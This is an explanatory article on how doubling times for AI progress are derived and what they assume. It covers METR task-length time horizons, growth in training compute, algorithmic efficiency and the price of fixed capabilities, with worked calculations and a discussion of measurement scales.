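# Doubling-time estimates for AI capability: what the figures assume and how they are derived

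## What a doubling time is and what it needs

A doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers quote doubling times for the computation used to train a model, the price of using one, and the length of the tasks a model can complete. The figures differ widely because they describe different quantities, models and years. A sentence such as "AI capability doubles every seven months" omits nearly all of these details.

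O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a paper on AI and post-growth economics. They extrapolated a seven-month doubling to arrive at AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" by 2030, or 200 times more capable than GPT-5. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are language models that OpenAI released in March 2023 and August 2025.) According to the paper's supplement, the data come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. They give the length of the tasks that each model completes with 80% success, measured by the time a human professional takes. O'Neill and colleagues divided each model's value by GPT-4's, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these ratios for ten GPT models, and extended the line to the end of 2030.

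So what doubled was the length of tasks. The caption of the chart has "task difficulty" instead, and the main text has "capable".

The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5000 is about 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take 86 months, from GPT-4's release to the spring of 2030. The multiple can also be converted back into minutes. METR put GPT-5's task length at 25 minutes for 80% success, according to a comment in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Two hundred times 25 minutes is about 83 hours, or two working weeks. In 2030 somebody can check a forecast that AI will complete two-week software tasks four times out of five, but not a forecast that it will be "5000 times more capable", because capability has no unit. O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

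### From a straight line to a doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it has reached

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

which is a straight line in t. The slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per month, and the height of the line at t = 0 is the logarithm of the starting value. This is why charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis: steady doubling looks straight on it. Two measurements, x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, are enough to solve for the doubling time:

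T = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(x₂/x₁)

With more than two measurements, analysts fit a line through all of them and take its slope. O'Neill and colleagues used natural logarithms, so their formula is T = ln 2 / slope, which gives the same doubling time.

A comment by tdo gives enough data to apply the formula. At 50% success, METR's figure was 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 3.7 months later. The ratio is 1.49, or 0.57 of a doubling, so T is about 6.5 months. At 80% success, the figures were 20 and 25 minutes, which is only 0.32 of a doubling, so T is about 11.5 months, even though the models and tasks are the same. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so the error in T can't be estimated from a pair of models, and a long series is much more useful.

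The formula also does not test whether the growth was exponential, since any two rising numbers produce a T. O'Neill and colleagues therefore screened their data. They kept 158 of the 298 series in a database, mainly by requiring that a straight line account for at least half of the variation in the logarithms and that the confidence interval not be too wide, and then chose 12 to publish. The screen is sensible, but it means that the 12 published doubling times describe series that had already passed a test for looking exponential.

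To turn a doubling time in months into a yearly growth factor, raise 2 to the power of 12/T.

| Doubling time | Growth factor in one year | Growth factor in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 4,096 |
| 3.6 months | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 4 months | 8 | 512 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 147 |
| 6 months | 4 | 64 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 35 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Doubling times of seven months and four months seem close, but two quantities that start equal and grow at those rates differ by a factor of more than 14 after three years. Percentages can also be misread, since a quantity that becomes 3.3 times as large has grown by 230%, not 330%. "Twice as fast" can be misleading too, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Going from seven months to three and a half raises that factor from 3.3 to nearly 11.

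### Which numbers can double

The formula contains the ratio x₂/x₁, and not every number used to describe AI models supports a ratio. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens argued that one should use only statistics that stay the same when one switches between equally good versions of a scale. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, illustrates such versions with length, which can be recorded in inches or centimetres.

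On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. If users rank five chatbots from worst to best, the scores 1 to 5 serve as well as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 900, so "twice as good" has no meaning. On an interval scale, differences have meaning but the zero is arbitrary. When a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading doubles, but the Fahrenheit reading only rises from 50 to 68. A ratio scale has a true zero, and only the unit is arbitrary. A task length that grows from 30 to 60 minutes also doubles when measured in hours, so its doubling time does not depend on the unit. Scores on a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number per model, have an arbitrary zero, so their growth can be given in points per year but not as a doubling time.

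A doubling time can mislead even when the quantity measured has a true zero. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 40% to 80% correct in one year. Its accuracy has doubled, its error rate has fallen by two-thirds, from 60% to 20%, and its odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) have risen sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. The formula then gives a doubling time of 12 months for accuracy, a halving time of 7.6 months for the error rate, and a doubling time of 4.6 months for the odds. All three calculations are correct, but accuracy cannot double again because it cannot exceed 100%, so its growth cannot stay exponential.

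Task length in minutes passes all of these tests, but a ratio scale of human time may not be a ratio scale of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that it is not. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he dropped the usual assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the curve from the data. It is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This matters for the 5000 because, although a doubling of task length is well defined, two doublings at different points on the scale can represent quite different amounts of progress.

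### What people count

Moore's law is the model case of a doubling time. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the number by 1,024 and the second by 32. Engineers can count transistors on a scale where zero means none and the unit stays the same from decade to decade, but the count does not measure usefulness. Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that usefulness grows only with the logarithm of the technology, so each doubling of a computer's memory adds the same amount of usefulness.

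In AI, four kinds of quantity have doubling times, and they lie at varying distances from this model.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and it comes closest to counting transistors.
- Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with an earlier method, so that halving the compute doubles the efficiency.
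- The price of a fixed capability is what a user pays for a given amount of work at a given level of performance; it falls, and analysts quote a halving time.
- A time horizon is the human time of the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, and METR obtains it by timing skilled people and then running models on the same tasks.

A New York Times article that The Indian Express republished compares METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, and the two are alike in following a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the Times reporter that METR had not expected "such a straight line". But unlike a transistor count, a time horizon requires human volunteers and a choice of success level, and it also depends on which tasks METR put into the test.

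### Three things called a baseline

The word "baseline" causes much confusion here because writers use it to mean the starting value of a trend, the earlier period against which they judge a speed-up, or human performance.

A starting value is the measured level, at a stated date, to which one applies a rate. In the claim about 2030, it is GPT-4's task length. The rate and the starting value can be wrong independently of each other, as ErnestScribbler (2026) shows in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in the calculation, the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift them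 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every value is 2.3 times too high, the 2.3 cancels in x₂/x₁ and the slope does not change. But the forecast does change. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches any given task length by about eight months.

A claim that progress has become "twice as fast" depends on the period used for comparison. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been gaining points on its own version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure is a ratio of two speeds in points per year, which an interval scale allows, and not a doubling time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la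 IA* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and relays METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a comparison with faster years would give a ratio below 1.9. Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter comparison. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, its threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold too.

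The human comparison is the third use. METR calls the people who attempt its tasks "baseliners", and its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix called "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". Errors in this baseline usually affect the starting value. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which nobody can test with the public data. If so, the times recorded for long tasks would be too short, and because this error would grow with task length, it would not cancel out and could affect the rate as well.

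### A complete statement

A doubling time is complete when it comes with the quantity and its unit, the success level if there is one, the set of models, the dates, a starting value and the uncertainty. One can work out what is lost by omitting each of these.

METR's figure for GPT-5 depends on the success level: it is 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The two differ by a factor of 5.5, or 17 months of progress at a seven-month doubling. The dates also matter. The New York Times article in The Indian Express gives a doubling time of roughly seven months over the years of METR's chart and three to four months for the more recent models, so "the METR trend" can mean a yearly factor of 3.3 or one of 8 to 16. The result also depends on the quantity measured. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI manages far shorter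 tasks in real work inside those companies than METR's benchmark would suggest.

When people quote a doubling time, they leave out the uncertainty first. For all 32 models in METR's data, O'Neill and colleagues give a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Doubling every seven months gives growth by a factor of 5,000 over 86 months. Over the same period, a doubling time of 6.0 months gives a factor of about 21,000, and one of 7.8 months gives about 2,100.

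Stated in full, the seven-month figure means that the time humans need for the METR tasks that AI models complete with 80% success doubled every 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8) across 32 models from February 2019 to November 2025. That time was about 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025.

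## Growth in training compute

Developers often leave a model's training compute out of their papers, so analysts estimate it in FLOP from what the developers do disclose. Published doubling times for compute are calculated from a trend line fitted to these estimates.

### Estimating the FLOP of one run

A language model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

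C ≈ 6 × N × D

If training repeats the data, D counts the tokens in every pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for these models N is the number of parameters used per token.

The research organisation Epoch AI lists the inputs for the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Estimation*, the methods page for a public database of AI models. The transformer had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula's result is too high mainly because about 62 million of the parameters form tables in which the model looks up words, which takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the formula gives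 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

When the size of the model or its data is unknown, analysts start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs. OpenAI disclosed that it trained iGPT-L, an image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second). At 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the training run used about 2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

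The two methods agree fairly well where both are possible. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and the results differed by about 6%. For four other systems, they differed by 11% to 47%. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three.

The error is much larger for closed models. Epoch AI gives its estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer has published the details, 10 when an important detail is ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests almost entirely on guesses about hardware and running time. GPT-4 is in the widest class. Its central estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which came out 34 months earlier, so the implied doubling time is about 5.5 months. If the GPT-4 figure is 31 times too low, the doubling time is 3 months, and if it is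 31 times too high, the doubling time is 30 months. An error that affects all models equally would cancel, as it does with task lengths, but errors in individual models average out only over a long series.

### From 3.4 months to 5.2

Analysts estimate the doubling time by fitting a line to the logarithm of each model's estimated training FLOP against its release date. They agree on this method but have disagreed about which models to include and which start date to use, and published doubling times have varied with those choices.

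OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) popularized the subject. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The sample was 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. Each system had to advance the state of the art and also be highly cited, historically important or in notable use. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (95% interval 4.3 to 9.0). A separate line fitted to 16 very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program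 AlphaGo in late 2015, gave a doubling time of 9.9 months.

OpenAI's estimate appears to have been right for its own period. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to September 2012 to December 2017, the remaining 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. They offered two explanations for the difference between OpenAI's estimate and their overall one. Growth may have slowed after 2017, or a few companies may have begun to spend far more than everyone else, producing unusually large training runs that made the trend steeper because they appear only near the end of OpenAI's window. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because the single fast trend did not continue. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. But they had picked out the large models by eye and then set the statistical threshold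 to match, and they said they were not confident in the distinction between these models and the rest.

Epoch AI used 333 estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024, and defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at its release. The exact cut-off has little effect, since any number from the top 5 to the top 20 gives a growth factor between 5.1 and 5.5 a year. Other choices change the result considerably, as the following fits from the same database show.

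| Models and starting date | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, from 2010 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 by compute, from 2010 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Top 10 since about 2018, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Top 10 since 2018, with those two | 3.3 | 7.0 months |
| All notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
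| Top 10 language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | 10.9 | 3.5 months |

Two game-playing programs account for the difference between 5.8 and 7.0 months. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is a defensible judgement. The 9.5 figure for language models mostly reflects catching up, since they started small and grew quickly until, around 2020, they were as large as anything else in the field. Their growth then slowed to the same pace as the rest of the field. The figure for OpenAI's flagships has a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6, which is so wide that the figure is close to useless.

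Epoch AI also tried a check that does not depend on the fit. Projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grows fourfold a year and 3 × 10²⁵ if it grows fivefold. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between them. This result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the fourfold and fivefold rates came from data that included GPT-4. Data available before GPT-3 would have given annual growth of 3.2 times for notable models or 6.9 times for frontier models, and the two resulting projections for GPT-4 would have differed by a factor of nearly nine.

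Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means the top 5 models by compute. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

### Money, chips and time

Epoch AI also broke the growth down by fitting a separate trend to each term of the hardware formula for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Their product is 3.6, below the 4.2 from a direct fit to total compute, because not every model has all three numbers on record. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation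 may have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have a figure for it.

Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. Epoch AI's newer figure is 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold growth a year (3.5 × 1.49), very near the measured growth in compute. The periods differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth. That spending includes the cost of longer training runs, which use the chips for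 more time.

Training time is the closest of these sources of growth to its limit. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. A developer who starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months a poor choice, and that the trend would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If run length then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5.

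### One run and the largest cluster

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. News reports often measure the scale of AI by the largest data centre instead, but a cluster's capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. OpenAI argued in 2018 that the compute used to train a single model was the relevant number because it was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

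According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the speed of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 9 months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost has grown 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold. The fastest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts.

The compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, while clusters grow only two and a half times. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 in this twofold gap, and another factor of about 1.4 remains. Some of the remainder may come from comparing different years and samples. Developers can also give one run a larger share of a cluster, or spread it over several. OpenAI used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that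 the compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer's compute can grow faster than that only while its share of the world's chips rises, which cannot continue forever. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production.

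There is currently spare computing capacity. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month. Based on the estimate for GPT-4 above, that is at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. Developers also use much of their capacity for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

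### GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although the exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

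Models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Until 2024, pre-training typically took a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Developers then introduced "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, having found ways to improve models with much more post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

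"Frontier" had referred to both the best-performing models and the largest, but after GPT-4 these were often different models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The trend for the largest models was still fivefold growth a year, or a factor of 56 over the same period. Based on the best-performing models, the doubling time for training compute would have been more than 19 months.

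Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. After that, further growth would have to come from larger runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, appears to fit that expectation, based on public information. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Total compute also depends on the length of the run, since the same chips produce three times as many FLOP in six months as in two.

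The largest training run in Epoch AI's account is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025, and fivefold annual growth from then implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but that is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that their sample favoured systems described in academic papers, and developers of leading models have since become more secretive. Where details are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores, based on how scores relate to compute in better-documented models. It advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects performance, because the reasoning would be circular.

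What to count as training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Its figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 cover only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Reasoning models also use extra compute to improve each answer, and no count of training FLOP includes it.

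Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, so it can meaningfully double, but it is an input to AI systems, not a measure of their ability. Epoch AI calls it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale. However, OpenAI built a better model than GPT-4.5 with less compute. The effect of a doubling depends on how efficiently developers use the compute, so a doubling time of 5.2 months does not by itself show how fast ability is growing. "Effective compute" accounts for efficiency by multiplying it by the amount of compute.

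## Algorithmic efficiency and the price of a fixed capability

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by holding performance fixed and estimating how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose a model released in 2023 took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a model released two years later reached the same score with 10²³ FLOP. The requirement fell tenfold, which is 3.3 halvings in 24 months, or one every 7.2 months. The same calculation works for the number of parameters a model needs or the price a user pays.

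Published halving times range from about one month to 16 months. Much of this spread comes from differences in the level of performance that researchers hold fixed and the older method they use as a reference.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet as their fixed level. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public re-implementations of later networks, trained each from scratch with mostly standard settings, and noted how many epochs (passes through the training images) it took to match AlexNet. The compute was then

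FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many FLOP per epoch. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute needed to reach this accuracy halved every 16 months.

The 44-fold estimate is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on its final accuracy.

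The choice of task affected the estimate even more. In machine translation, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to match its performance, so the compute required halved every 6 months. OpenAI's retraining of its program for the video game Dota gave a halving time of 25 days, but that figure came from two months' work by one team, and Hernandez and Brown did not treat it as comparable.

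Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that when progress is measured against a single threshold, the result depends on how hard that threshold is. An old method can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes algorithmic progress look small, but it might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, which makes progress look enormous. Hernandez and Brown's measurement also starts when AlexNet first reached its accuracy, so it leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. For this reason, they thought their factor of 44 might be far too low.

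### A scaling law with a time term

A regression can use models at every level of performance, not just those that reach one threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu related the performance of image models to their training compute and year of release. Their mean estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's estimate, but the 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months included the older figure.

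Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. To bring in algorithmic progress, they assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective with time, and replaced N and D by

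N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the date of publication and Y₀ a reference year. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates of improvement add up:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months through better methods alone.

Ho and colleagues fitted this law to language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). They also compared about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

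The trend implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, since nobody in 2014 trained a model with thousands of times the usual compute. Better methods and larger training runs arrived together, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects on the loss. The fit also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text. It covers only pre-training, in a period that ended before reasoning models, so it is now best read as an estimate of past progress.

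### The slope that decides the answer

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate for Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They gave each model a capability score C from its results on many benchmarks, with the method that also produces the ECI, and related it to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated within families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. The estimate was then used to calculate b for every model, which showed how fast b rose among the best ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

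The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Since k is the divisor in an exponent, a small error in k changes the factor a lot. With a yearly gain of 0.30, a k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.5, and a k of 0.12 gives 12. The results below, from the same paper, are for the models with the best scores at their release, except in the last row.

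| Basis of the estimate | Factor per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA | 5 | 2 to 10 | 5.2 months |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4 | 1 to 10 | 6.0 months |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20 | 7 to 50 | 2.8 months |
| Average k of the three families | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| k from all models with a compute estimate | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 | 8.4 months |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 | 3.6 months |

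Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They expected the estimate from all models to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Fitting a line through all of them therefore attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

For the direct comparison, they looked for later models that reached a similar score with less compute, but they considered this method unreliable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap arose because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute, but the method would count it as a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, equivalent to about 240 million-fold in a year.

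### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) mainly uses the direct comparison. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) The analysis separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something an earlier model could already do. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the best models, for a given growth in compute.

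Researchers can measure catch-up from release dates, scores and compute estimates. To measure progress at the frontier, they must estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's level. Nobody tests this at full scale, so they train or collect smaller models and extrapolate, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the Llama families.

MIRI used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set thresholds every five points. For each threshold, it listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it, kept those that used less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, which is a halving time of about three months. The 60-fold figure in the title corresponds to a halving time of two months and comes from a weighted average of the logarithms,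 with weights that MIRI chose by judgement.

The yearly factor varied widely by threshold. It was about 2 at 50 points, based on only two models, and about 30,000 at 45 points. The line at 45 points starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less estimated compute. MIRI acknowledges in its full post that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. When a critic in the comments objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B largely determined the result, MIRI left both out, and the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The median therefore seems the better summary, and the critic also preferred it.

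The method is biased even after two models are dropped, because it keeps whichever model has the lowest compute estimate. A single estimate that is much too low can therefore set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year because of a couple of mistaken entries in Epoch AI's database. Later models may also score better because their developers trained for the benchmarks in the index, and reasoning models gain points from compute that is not counted in training FLOP.

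Taking other studies into account, MIRI estimates a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. It used this rate to forecast the least compute that would reach a score of 65 by September 2026, starting from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The critic's forecast for the same quantity implied a factor of 12.7, so the two disagreed much less about the next year than one would expect from the argument over the figure of 60.

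### Distillation and better data

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's training FLOP do not include the compute used to train the larger model. This omission does not matter for predicting how soon many companies will be able to afford today's best capabilities, because the larger model already exists. At the frontier there is no better model to learn from, so a distilled model's low training compute is weak evidence of how cheaply a developer could have reached a new level of capability.

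MIRI kept distilled models in its data, while Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate. Putting them back changed the result only from about 6 to about 5, although developers disclose distillation so rarely that neither version of the data can be clean. Distillation alone therefore does not explain why Ho, Denain and colleagues get 6 and MIRI gets 16 or 60. The difference in method explains much of the gap, since the direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a median of 10.

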